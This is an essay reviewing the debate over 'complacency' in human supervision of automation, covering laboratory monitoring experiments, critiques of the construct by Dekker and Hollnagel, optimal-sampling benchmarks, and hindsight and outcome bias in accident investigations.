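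The laboratory evidence on complacency comes mostly from people who supervised gauges, simulated air traffic or a simulated life-support system for a few hours. Aerossurance collects much broader uses of the word. The pilot of a Brasilia, a small turboprop airliner, doubled the rate of climb after a request from the cabin crew and nearly caused a fatal accident. Tony Kern, whose book on flight discipline Dekker and Hollnagel also cite, called this "creeping complacency". An inquiry into a soldier's death while sports parachuting described an organisation's approach to safety as complacent. In these examples, the word covers a rash action and organisational failings that had little to do with watching a display.

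People who use the word "complacency" beyond automation tend to apply the research findings there too. A safety manager at a parachute club, for example, might read that simple practice doesn't remove complacency and decide that more practice for her instructors would be pointless, although the research was about people supervising machines.

Extending a term is reasonable when researchers gather new evidence in the new setting. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) reports a study in which 90 people solved traffic-route problems with advice from an AI system, which gave reasons for its advice to only some of them. The reasons lowered people's potential for complacency on a measure of using the system to lighten their workload, but not on a measure of neglecting to monitor, and they increased complacent behaviour. The term "complacency" therefore covered three quantities that did not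 change together, roughly as Dekker and Hollnagel would have expected.

### Performance instead of states of mind

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers rely less on inferred, uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. They reasoned that a model describes what is essential about a performance, and researchers then measure the model's parameters. If a model of monitoring includes the time between looks, researchers know to record eye movements, but if it includes self-satisfaction, they have to guess at it from a questionnaire or from the result. Senders's model does well by this standard because its main quantities are the bandwidth of a dial and the frequency and length of looks.

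In a 1993 book that the paper cites, Hollnagel had already modelled performance by how much control people have over a situation. At one extreme they act almost at random, and at the other they plan several steps ahead. In between, they may follow a familiar procedure or respond to whatever is most noticeable. An operator who deals with calls and alarms as they come in is doing the latter, which Hollnagel calls opportunistic control. A researcher could recognise it from the order of her actions, and would then predict that she will miss a temperature that climbs slowly and silently.

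Hollnagel's term "opportunistic control" is an improvement on "complacent" only if the researcher identifies the condition before he knows whether the operator missed anything. If he infers opportunistic control from the miss, the explanation is just as circular, so he needs a measure of control that is separate from the miss.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024), published twenty years after the paper on folk models, continues in the same direction, though it doesn't discuss complacency. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as designers and managers imagine it from work as people do it, and argue that systems function because people adjust what they do to bridge the gap. One of their examples is a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods, in which anaesthetic teams found that a new monitoring system, as supplied, didn't let them follow rapid changes in a patient's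 blood pressure. Before each procedure, the teams went through an elaborate set-up to get a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking people why it makes sense to them to work as they do, and what gets in their way.

### "Human error" as the start of an inquiry

The argument over "complacency" is part of a larger one over "human error", in which Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, was one of Dekker's main allies. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* begins with the astronomer Maskelyne, who fired his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because Kinnebrook's observations didn't match his own. Maskelyne blamed Kinnebrook and looked no further, but another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic factors that made such observations imprecise.

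In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker calls human error a symptom of failure and argues that investigations should start with it, whatever it is called. He credits the idea to Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who in 1947 analysed 460 "pilot error" experiences with aircraft controls and tried to understand why the mistakes had made sense to the pilots.

"Complacency" can be another name for error. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, complains that investigators still end with errors "under more fashionable labels". In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (2007), he invents a dialogue in which one speaker explains errors by poor decisions and failures to prioritise attention. The other replies that this is relabelling, since a poor decision is itself an error. Dekker also describes a study in which psychologists and air traffic controllers watched controllers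 at work and counted their errors. The two groups agreed on very few. The controllers being watched said both groups were wrong, because the supposed errors were deliberate ways of managing problems.

Dekker and Woods had applied this outlook to automation in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), where they also treated some of the field's broad terms as folk models. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the kind of list that engineers had used since the 1950s to divide work between people and machines. Dekker and Woods argued that when a machine takes over part of a job, it also changes what the person has to do in the rest of it.

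If the critics are right, Parasuraman's measure of complacency compares two different jobs. In the 1993 experiment, a person monitoring the gauges by hand had 16 faults to find every ten minutes, while a person backing up the more reliable software had two. Rare faults may be harder to find, whatever the person's attitude. The comparison still shows that people miss a larger share of faults when backing up automation, but it doesn't show that complacency is the reason.

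### Keeping the word or dropping it

Moray and Inagaki, like Dekker and Hollnagel, hold that a missed failure doesn't prove bad monitoring, and they also object that calling operators "complacent" blames them. The two pairs' ideas also have common roots. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Dekker, Cook and colleagues (2010) count Senders and Moray among the pioneers of their own view of error.

But Moray and Inagaki keep the concept and ask for a test, whereas Dekker and Hollnagel would rather do without it. Dekker and Hollnagel's 2004 paper doesn't cite Moray and Inagaki. When Dekker cited them in 2015, he wrote that they had shown complacency to be "nonsense". This overstates their result, since an operator can be complacent under their definition. SKYbrary's article similarly overstates the case when it says defective monitoring is impossible to establish because nobody can define the optimum.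 Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimum for the task battery, although they needed many assumptions to do so.

An explicit benchmark would largely answer the complaint that the charge of complacency cannot be refuted, because a record showing that the operator looked as often as the benchmark prescribes would clear her. But the accuser must not be free to choose the benchmark afterwards. Suppose the tank operator checked once an hour, a check costs 1, and the controller fails once in 1,000 hours. By the square-root rule given earlier, she checked too rarely if an hour of undetected failure costs more than 2,000 and too often if it costs less. An investigator who settles on 3,000 after the accident, without an independent reason, can find her complacent as easily as he could without a benchmark.

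An optimal-sampling benchmark only half answers the complaint about relabelling. It replaces "complacent" with two numbers, how often the operator looked and how often she should have, which are the measurable specifics that Dekker and Hollnagel asked for. But the numbers don't show why she looked too seldom. She may have believed a manual that overstated the system's reliability, or the display may have been hard to see. And once a report gives both numbers, the word "complacent" adds little except reproach. Moray and Inagaki could reply that people need a short name for looking too seldom, but "undersampling" would do.

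Requiring a benchmark helps least with overgeneralisation. Anyone who had to produce a benchmark before using the word "complacency" would notice that a calculation for a tank controller doesn't apply to a parachute club. But people can misuse benchmarks too, for example by applying Senders's line for moving dials to a storage tank. Researchers also can't stop other people from using an ordinary English word in its ordinary sense.

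Better benchmarks won't resolve a further disagreement. In the terms of Hollnagel and Dekker's 2024 paper, a model of ideal checking describes work as an outsider imagines it. A researcher who recorded how often the anaesthetic teams looked at the manufacturer's original display might have found them undersampling badly, because they were reading the screen they had built for themselves. On this view, a gap between the record and the benchmark is a reason to ask what the operator knew that the modeller didn't. Moray and Inagaki could agree to ask that, and then use the answer to correct the model.

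In his 2007 paper, Dekker goes further and denies that errors exist as facts independent of the people who classify them. The sampling critique doesn't depend on this claim. How often an operator looked and what a stated model prescribes are both matters of fact. People can reasonably dispute whether the model fits her job, but to do so they need to know how she actually does it.

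## Replies in defence of the construct

Four years after *Human factors and folk models*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a reply defending three constructs, which are theoretical quantities that researchers infer from measurements. The three were mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around her and what is likely to happen next.

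The 2008 reply to Dekker and Hollnagel defends three constructs related to complacency but not complacency itself, although Dekker and Hollnagel had made it their main example. The case for complacency therefore has to come mostly from other work.

### Constructs and claims

Parasuraman and colleagues answered that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own ratings, and can supplement those measures with computational models. They also held that the constructs are distinct from performance. The distinction matters because if "high workload" were only another name for poor performance, it could not explain poor performance.

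They rejected the charge that nothing could refute such ideas. The best argument for their position is that a construct is not a claim, so it cannot be true or false, but claims that use it can be tested. For example, we can refute the claim that water boils at 60 degrees at sea level by measuring its temperature. Similarly, an experiment can refute the claim that operators with a high workload miss more automation failures, whatever one thinks of the word "workload".

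This defence is too permissive, though, because it would also justify luck as a construct. Anyone could write a questionnaire about luck and test whether lucky people have fewer accidents. A construct has to help researchers work out something they could not have worked out without it. For complacency, that would mean predicting missed failures better than is possible from the operator's workload and the system's failure rate alone.

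In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the loose use of "complacency" in accident reports doesn't discredit laboratory work in which researchers state exactly what they measured. They also described complacency as an active process, not a passive state, in which an operator with too much to do shifts her attention from the automation to her manual tasks.

That description brings Parasuraman and Manzey's position close to Moray and Inagaki's, because an ideal operator would shift her attention in the same direction. We still need a benchmark to judge whether a real operator shifts too much of it.

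### The folk-model charges applied to complacency

In 2000, before Dekker and Hollnagel made their complaint about relabelling, Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky published a possible answer to it. This was a connectionist model of complacency, a simulated network of simple units that learns as the links between them grow stronger or weaker. On their account, a person working beside reliable automation learns not to respond, and recovers if she takes the task back for a while. The model doesn't use contentment or overconfidence, so it does break complacency into smaller parts.

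A much cruder rule than theirs roughly illustrates this. Suppose that an operator's readiness to respond to the gauges runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 1. It falls by a tenth of its current value each time the software corrects a malfunction, and rises by a tenth of its distance from 1 each time she corrects one herself. In every ten-minute block, the software corrects 14 of the 16 malfunctions and she catches the other two.

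| Point in the session | Readiness to respond |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 |
| After 10 minutes with the software | about 0.29 |
| After 20 minutes with the software | about 0.16 |
| After 10 more minutes, doing the gauges by hand | about 0.84 |
| After 10 more minutes with the software | about 0.26 |

The rule produces a decline within 20 minutes, a recovery under manual control and a second decline. It also predicts that software correcting only 9 of 16 malfunctions will leave the operator's readiness at about 0.44, more than three times the 0.125 it approaches with the more reliable software. Bagheri and Jamieson found better detection with the less reliable software, but the 1993 experiment found no difference. The rule also predicts that people whose software alternates between the two levels of reliability will perform between the other two groups, but in 1993 they did far better than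 both. Learning from the software's successes, at least in this simple form, therefore can't fully explain the 1993 result.

The complacency effect did not appear when people had only one task, as in Thackray and Touchstone's study, which counts against the charge that no evidence could challenge the construct. A critic could object that defenders add a new condition whenever the effect fails to appear, but Parasuraman's group tested the condition they added, that people must have competing tasks.

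The charge is stronger against a later version of the attention account, in which people can look at the gauges without attending to them. This version would explain Duley and colleagues' result, and the Berlin recall test gives it some support. Without a separate test of attention, however, both looking away from the display and looking straight at it count as complacency.

The defenders' weakest reply is to the charge of overgeneralisation. Their laboratory results support a claim about how attention tends to shift, but an investigator cannot learn from them how often a pilot with 10,000 hours looks at an instrument, or what share of failures she would miss.

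### Defining a construct by its measure

Dekker and three colleagues replied to the 2008 paper in 2010, in an article about the field's "epistemological self-confidence", its confidence that it knows what it claims to know. They argued that constructs partly create what researchers then appear to discover. There are hundreds of studies of situation awareness because researchers adopted the concept, so their number is not independent evidence that the concept corresponds to anything, just as the many skulls phrenologists measured were not evidence for phrenology.

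This is a good reply to anyone who defends a construct by the size of its literature, but a weaker one to anyone who cites a prediction that could have failed. Someone who believed in complacency could not have guaranteed the large gap between the two groups in the 1993 experiment.

In 2014 Joost de Winter, a human-factors researcher in Delft, proposed treating the constructs as operational, as a compromise. This means that the measuring procedure defines the construct, which need not correspond to anything in the operator's head. He has since taught that workload is the measurement itself, so that in a clearly defined experiment, for example, wider pupils simply mean higher workload.

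For complacency, this would make Parasuraman's measure, the shortfall from unaided monitoring, only a number, so nobody would need to ask whether the operator felt self-satisfied.

A drawback of defining complacency by the procedure used to measure it is that every procedure defines its own construct. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, how long one group was judged complacent depended on whether the measure was missed failures or eye movements. A strict operationalist would have to say that these are two quantities with the same name, and that a finding about one may not hold for the other.

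Workload has the same problem. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, note that textbooks distinguish workload from task demands, effort and performance. Yet the most widely used questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, asks about all of these. Other measures of workload, such as reaction times and physiological signs, correlate only weakly with one another.

Operationalism should also please critics of accident reports. Measuring Parasuraman's shortfall requires the same person to monitor the system with and without automation. No one did this with the control-room operator, so her complacency is operationally undefined, and the investigator who attributes the accident to complacency is using the word in a different sense.

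### Dekker's answer to operationalism

In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker called the compromise an "ethical cop-out", because people outside the laboratory take the constructs to be real states of mind and blame operators for them. He described a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. A coroner used a similar phrase for the crew of an American jet whose bomb killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007. According to Dekker, American investigators combined complacency with situation awareness to explain why an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in an accident that killed 49 people.

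He also invented a cross-examination in which a lawyer, citing a leading journal, gets a doctor to agree that accurate situation awareness is integral to the best care. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that a combination of drugs had caused this patient problems 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor did not know, and the lawyer ends the questioning there.

Misuse in court doesn't make a construct invalid. Prosecutors have misused DNA statistics too, and geneticists responded by correcting them. But Dekker's objection is stronger for situation awareness and complacency than it would be for most scientific terms, because nobody can go back and measure what a dead pilot was attending to, whereas a laboratory can retest a blood sample.

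Dekker wrote that he would like to see people who champion the construct help defend practitioners accused of losing it, but that he did not know whether anybody could. A strict operationalist could try by testifying that the term has meaning only where someone has made the measurement, and that nobody had done so in this case. A jury might not be persuaded.

Dekker also criticised Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, which links complacency to a bias in attention and a loss of situation awareness, by applying John Flach's warning about circular explanations to it. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring attention before anything goes wrong, as the Berlin group did. But such measurements don't always predict who will make an error, since some of the people misled by the Berlin group's aid had checked its earlier diagnoses much as everyone else had.

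### Whether systems lose awareness

*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), published alongside Dekker's article, accepts most of his complaint but keeps the construct. On this view, situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people, equipment and documents, so the system loses it, not the people in it. Researchers should therefore study how information passes between the parts, without having to guess what anyone is thinking.

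The reply discusses a collision at a level crossing near Kerang, in the Australian state of Victoria, that killed 11 train passengers. A truck driver had used the crossing about once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He checked the warning lights but did not perceive that they were flashing. Prosecutors charged him with failing to keep a proper lookout, and a jury acquitted him. The reply adds that people who knew of earlier near misses had not passed the information on, a risk assessment had raised too little concern to bring forward an upgrade, and physical features hid the approaching train.

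After some 360 crossings without a train, anyone would expect none, much as people come to expect no faults from reliable software. But this driver did look at the lights, so he may not have been complacent by a test based only on how often he checked. The list of failures elsewhere is also far more useful to a railway than a verdict on his attention.

The new wording adds much less than the list does. In the reply's version of Flach's exchange, the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property, and we know it is emergent because individual cognition cannot account for it. That explains the collision no better than "he was complacent" does. The useful step was asking who knew about the near misses. If investigators began to write that the *system* was complacent, they would spread the blame without learning anything new.

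### The dispute since 2024

Hollnagel and Dekker returned to the subject in December 2024 without answering either the 2008 or the 2010 defence. They started from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that engineers install automation because it does a job more reliably than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. They argued that human factors treats the variability of human performance as a liability to be removed through training or design, although systems depend on that variability. They wrote that the field has invented a "Worker-as-Imagined", who complies most of the time but becomes creative when necessary.

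Applied to monitoring, Hollnagel and Dekker's argument is surprisingly close to Parasuraman and Manzey's. Hollnagel and Dekker regard it as an asset that operators shift attention from a system that rarely fails to work that needs it. Parasuraman and Manzey call this shift complacency when it goes too far and performance suffers. The two pairs could be describing the same operator, but they would disagree about whether to name her behaviour after its occasional bad result.

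Two months earlier, de Winter and Eisma, who had repeated Senders's dial experiment, had criticised the constructs on different grounds. They listed complacency with human error, workload and situation awareness as terms that lack internal consistency and predict little. They were mainly concerned with workload and situation awareness, and they recommended operationalism so that nobody would mistake a construct for a cause.

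Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, replied that the 2008 paper had "thoroughly debunked" Dekker and Hollnagel's critique. That claim is too strong for complacency, because the 2008 paper defended three other constructs. Endsley and Sasangohar also cited a meta-analysis of 243 studies by Endsley herself, the researcher most closely associated with situation awareness. Of the studies that used objective measures of situation awareness, 89 per cent found that these predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46.

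In their rejoinder in *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) preferred another meta-analysis, by Bakdash and colleagues, which puts the correlation at 0.26. Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash's group ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person with above-average awareness will also perform above average about 65 times in 100 at the higher correlation and 58 times at the lower one, compared with 50 by chance. A correlation of either size could help a designer compare two displays but would not justify a conclusion about one operator on one day.

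De Winter and Eisma also doubt that a correlation of this size shows much. They say almost any self-reported quality, including self-confidence, correlates with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5. They want researchers to show how low situation awareness differs from being distracted or forgetful, or from believing afterwards that one could have done better. Complacency needs the same test, which the experiments comparing missed failures under different conditions do not provide.

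The two pairs also disagree about real cars, where overgeneralisation matters most. De Winter and Eisma argue that human-factors researchers have warned for decades that people who supervise automation inevitably become complacent and lose vigilance, yet sales of cars with automated driving features keep rising with no indication of a significant increase in fatal accidents. They cite a study of Tesla drivers who remained "functionally vigilant", responding effectively when driving became difficult.

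Endsley and Sasangohar point to recalls and to documented deaths involving Teslas. They add that American manufacturers don't have to publish detailed accident data, so nobody can properly compare crash rates with and without the automation in similar conditions. If they are right about the data, the lack of an increase in deaths is weak evidence against complacency. The documented deaths are equally weak evidence for it, because people also crash when they drive by hand.

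Researchers could collect some of the missing evidence. De Winter and Eisma complain that hundreds of simulator studies have tested drivers who get a warning and five to seven seconds to take over. Researchers have hardly studied silent take-overs, in which the driver has to notice a problem that the car has not detected. Silent take-overs are the road equivalent of the gauge malfunctions that the software missed in 1993, and studies of them would bear most directly on complacency in cars.

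The rejoinder also challenges any defence of constructs that rests on prediction alone. De Winter and Eisma expect AI to forecast performance directly from large amounts of data, without using constructs. To demonstrate this, they had a Google model rate pictures of nine instrument dials from a 1949 study by Grether, and the ratings correlated strongly with how often 176 people had misread the dials. Nine dials is a small sample, and Grether's results may have been in the model's training data. But if constructs are useful only for prediction, a better predictor would still make them redundant.

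However, a designer who can only predict that an operator will probably miss the next fault still doesn't know whether to move the display, reduce the operator's other work or tell her how often the system fails. The attention account suggests which of these to try, and this may be a better argument for it than any correlation.

*As some things fade, others amplify* (2026), another response to de Winter and Eisma, treats criticism of this kind as healthy and concedes that the field is less relevant than it should be, but does not take a side on constructs.

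### What still divides the sides

Dekker objects to the word "complacency" and to how prosecutors and investigators use it, and he holds researchers partly responsible for those uses. The defenders regard misuse as a reason to use the word more carefully. The two sides now disagree mainly about what scientists owe to people who will never read their definitions, rather than about the experimental results, so more laboratory data cannot settle the dispute.

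Evidence could settle the narrower question of whether complacency predicts anything in real work. Researchers would have to record where operators look over months of ordinary shifts, before any failure, and then check whether those who looked least later missed more failures than expected from their workload and the system's record. A clear result would greatly weaken one side's case about prediction, but a court could not use it to establish what one operator was attending to in the four minutes before an alarm.

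## Hindsight and outcome bias in accident reports

An accident investigator knows how events turned out, which the operator did not know at the time. Psychologists have measured two ways this knowledge distorts judgement. Hindsight bias is judging an event more foreseeable after learning its outcome, and outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Either can lead an investigator to conclude that an operator who missed a failure was complacent, even if the investigator has no wish to blame anyone.

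### Judging what was foreseeable

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account had four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which ending had happened. The sentence named a different ending for each group, so it was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account. The table gives the average estimates for the war from groups of 20 students.

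| Ending | Students who knew no ending | Students told that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students gave an ending a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The proportional increase in odds was larger for endings that had seemed less likely beforehand.

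The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. The account included a statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. When he asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, the difference was 8.7 points. This last task resembles that of an accident investigator, who has to work out what an operator could have expected before the failure.

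Some of the change could be legitimate learning, as Fischhoff acknowledged. Someone who had seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise his estimate of a Gurkha victory from 50 to 60 per cent if they won a fifth. But he would be wrong to think he would have said 60 per cent beforehand, and the students in the later experiments made this kind of mistake.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants, and two later failures. In the successful study, a typical person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73 per cent of those who didn't. One of the later studies was counted as a failure because the difference was not statistically significant, which can happen even when an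 effect is real if the sample is too small. The bias is probably real, but its size in any given setting is uncertain.

### Judging the decision itself

Hindsight bias changes people's view of the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether outcomes also affect how people judge a decision when they already know the odds. They had 20 students rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a bypass operation would raise a 55-year-old man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

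The decision was the same in both versions, and on life expectancy alone it was a good one. A 92 per cent chance of 15 more years gives an average of 13.8 years, compared with 10 without the operation.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no but still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successes.

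In another experiment, people rated someone's choice between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have won. An operator takes a similar risk whenever she looks away from one display to check another, since something may go wrong on the first before she looks back.

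Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger difference than in the original study. Only 44 participants said outcomes should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success.

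Most participants thought outcomes should count, and might deny that the difference was a bias. However, all of them had correctly stated the 8 per cent risk before they rated the decision, so they learned nothing more from the man's death about whether the operation had been a good bet.

Professionals judge this way too. Woods and Cook describe a 1991 study in which Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthesiologists to assess the care in cases that differed only in outcome. The anaesthesiologists tended to rate the same care as substandard when the patient had come to harm and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Woods and colleagues, in the 1994 edition of *Behind Human Error*, cite a similar finding for military officers judging another officer's decisions.

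Trained accident investigators may do better than anaesthesiologists and officers, but their training would have to go beyond a warning. According to Woods and colleagues, people who have been told about hindsight bias and warned to guard against it still show it.

### From a missed failure to a finding of complacency

Suppose the control-room operator supervises 30 automated systems, including the storage tank. She looks at each one every half hour, as the plant's procedure requires. Each look takes ten seconds, and each system fails about once in 1,000 hours. When the tank controller fails, the temperature reaches the alarm level in four minutes. She will look at the tank within those four minutes in only 13 per cent of failures, so in the other 87 per cent the alarm will sound before she notices.

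The investigation begins because one of these failures did some damage. Over 1,000 hours there are 15,000 four-minute periods. The operator looks at the tank in 2,000 of them, and on average one period in 15,000 contains a failure. So for every unchecked period that ends in an alarm, about 15,000 other unchecked periods pass without harm. Nobody investigates those because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well.

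The investigator works back from the alarm, so he only has to consider the display that would have revealed the fault. The operator had 30 displays to monitor and no reason to prefer that one. To be sure of catching every failure before its alarm, she would have had to look at all 30 every four minutes, which is impossible because 30 ten-second looks take five minutes.

Next the investigator asks whether the operator should have expected trouble. Like Fischhoff's students, he will tend to overestimate how likely the failure seemed beforehand and how relevant the clues to it looked at the time. A slight flicker in the reading an hour earlier can look like a warning in hindsight. Even if he remembers that he is using hindsight, he may still fail to correct for it.

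The reviewer is left wondering why the operator didn't look at something so obviously important. Woods and Cook argue that reviewers assume people should have noticed any information physically in front of them. The reviewers overlook the work of picking out the few relevant readings from many, and attribute the failure to a lack of effort or motivation. "Complacency" is one such explanation. Woods and colleagues found that anaesthesiologists similarly used "vigilance" to mean trying hard, although psychologists use it for a mental process and skill.

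Outcome bias also affects how investigators judge the routine itself. A half-hourly check would have seemed acceptable the day before the failure, but afterwards it seems lax. An investigator may think so even while accepting that the controller failed only once in 1,000 hours, just as the students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the odds and still criticised the gamble when it lost.

His report may then pass the bias on to its readers. Woods and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie, in which people showed more hindsight bias when they read a causal explanation of an outcome than when chance had produced it. If readers of accident reports react the same way, attributing the miss to complacency could make the failure look more foreseeable than a bare account of the events would.

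### What investigators look for

An investigator's assumptions about accidents also affect what they find. *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2011) reviews several studies of this. In Sweden, researchers found that accident investigators in some industries, such as rail, tended to attribute events to individual error, while those in other industries paid more attention to the conditions in which people worked. Another study found that professional investigators did not agree on what the term "human factor" meant.

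Reiman and Rollenhagen add that an investigator who looks for human errors after an accident will always find some. People often depart from written rules in work that goes well, yet some investigators treat any departure as a cause. If the operator skipped a form on the day of the accident, the investigator needs to know whether the operator and her colleagues also skipped it on days without an accident.

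Woods and colleagues estimate that people typically attribute about 75 per cent of critical incidents in large, complex systems to human error. Because this figure is based on people's judgements, it doesn't show how often operators were the main cause. One reason people blame human error so often is that someone is nearly always operating the system when it fails. Tracing causes back beyond that person is difficult, because the investigator has to reconstruct what the operator knew and was attending to.

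Cook, Woods and McDonald saw some of this in 1991, when they examined every incident in one medical service over six months. When incidents involved awkward computer equipment, the service's own reviews rarely considered how the equipment and its users interacted, and concentrated on the individuals and on how staff should work around the equipment. This is good evidence about that service, though other services may do better.

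According to *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors*, however, most official inquiries into such scandals explained them by local organisation or the wider health system, even when the inquiry was specifically about the wrongdoing of individuals. Inquiries very rarely held individuals responsible for the failure. Investigators therefore do not inevitably blame the person closest to the event. Public inquiries may differ from internal reviews because they have more time and a wider remit, or because an employer has more to lose by criticising its own equipment.

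Hindsight also affects judgments that blame the organisation. A manager who ignored the one memo that turned out to matter may have received a thousand others that week. A commentary printed with the 2003 version of Fischhoff's paper argues that people who try to improve systems instead of eliminating individual errors can also overestimate how noticeable the important information was.

### A benchmark set without the accident

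Judging a checking routine by its one failure is outcome bias, so Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from a miss is also an objection to that bias. Their remedy, comparing the operator's routine with a benchmark, counters the bias because the investigator can work out the benchmark without knowing whether a failure occurred on her shift. He can then judge her routine as he would have the day before the failure.

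Earlier sections noted that an accuser can choose the benchmark's figures to suit his case. Hindsight can skew an honest investigator's figures too. The operator in the earlier example had seen no failures in 3,000 hours, and her best interval between checks was 52 minutes if she began by thinking all failure rates equally likely. If the controller then fails, the same reasoning gives an expected rate of one failure in 1,500 hours and a best interval of 37 minutes. She should check every 37 minutes from then on. An investigator who says she should have done so on the day of the accident has calculated correctly but used evidence she didn't have.

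The error matters more when a failure must be caught by a deadline. In the earlier illustration, checking every 15 minutes is best if the system fails more than once in 250,000 hours, and never checking is best if it fails less often. Suppose the true rate is one in 400,000 hours. If hindsight doubles the investigator's estimate, as it doubled the odds for Fischhoff's students, he will estimate one in 200,000. An operator who never checked will seem grossly negligent to him, even though never checking was the best strategy.

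An investigator can make the same mistake with the cost of a failure. Suppose that nine failures in ten do no damage and the tenth costs 80,000 for every hour that it goes undetected. The average cost is 8,000 an hour, so the best interval between checks is half an hour for a controller that fails once in 1,000 hours. After a costly failure, the investigator may use 80,000 instead of the average, because that is what happened, and conclude that the operator should have checked every nine and a half minutes.

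Investigators can reduce these errors by taking the figures from documents written before the accident, or from people who don't know about it. Woods and colleagues describe a similar method, the neutral observer criterion, in which the investigator asks comparable practitioners how they would have interpreted the situation and what they would have done at each point, without telling them how it ended. Withholding the outcome is important because Aiyer and colleagues found that people who read that the operation had succeeded were more likely to think that most others would have chosen it.

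One weakness of this method is that practitioners who receive a detailed record of one shift will probably guess that something went wrong. The investigator could include records of several ordinary shifts along with it. He can also consider other outcomes, which Woods and colleagues report as the most successful way to reduce hindsight bias in experiments. For the tank, he might write down how the same shift, with the same checks of the displays, could have ended without an alarm.

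### Learning from accidents and finding neglect

Investigators need hindsight, because an accident reveals hazards that nobody had noticed. Staff at the plant now know that its tank can go from normal to the alarm level in four minutes, and that a half-hourly look will usually miss the change. Woods and colleagues write that thorough analyses often find earlier incidents in which similar conditions did less harm. Investigators can recognise many of these only once they know what to look for.

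Fischhoff worried that hindsight bias prevents people from learning. If a failure seems to have been obvious all along, a reviewer has little reason to change his beliefs about the system and can only blame the person who missed it. Recognising that the failure was a surprise would give him a reason to ask what else he doesn't know about the system.

A bad outcome can also be fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in their experiments by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. Investigators seldom have so much information, and Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only the outcome can reasonably start by suspecting a poor decision. But as with the busy operator's warning light, the suspicion should be weak if good monitoring would often have led to the same outcome.

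Outcome bias protects careless operators as well as harming careful ones. Suppose an operator should check a system every half hour but checks it every five hours, and the system fails on average once in 1,000 hours. In a month of 160 working hours there is an 85 per cent chance that it won't fail, in which case nobody will have a reason to examine her conduct. An employer who compared ordinary shifts with a benchmark would notice how rarely she checks, and might find more complacency than accident reports reveal.

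Some people do neglect their duty, and an explanation that refers only to the system can hide this. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks*, the psychologist James Reason, whose work did much to turn attention from individuals to organisations, worried that this shift might have gone too far, towards an approach in which nobody is accountable. Reiman and Rollenhagen cite his idea of a "just culture", which distinguishes reasonable from unreasonable blame. An operator who signs for checks she never made deserves blame under any sensible version of that distinction, and the evidence against her is the same whether or not the tank overheats.

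## What each view asks of an accident investigator

An investigator who has guarded against hindsight still has to choose which facts to collect. The three positions on complacency lead to different choices and different conclusions.

| Position | Evidence to collect | Conclusion the evidence allows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency is a measurable effect | The operator's other work, how reliable the automation had been, and which failures she had met in training | The conditions in which people tend to miss failures were present | Less competing work, and practice with failures that nothing announces |
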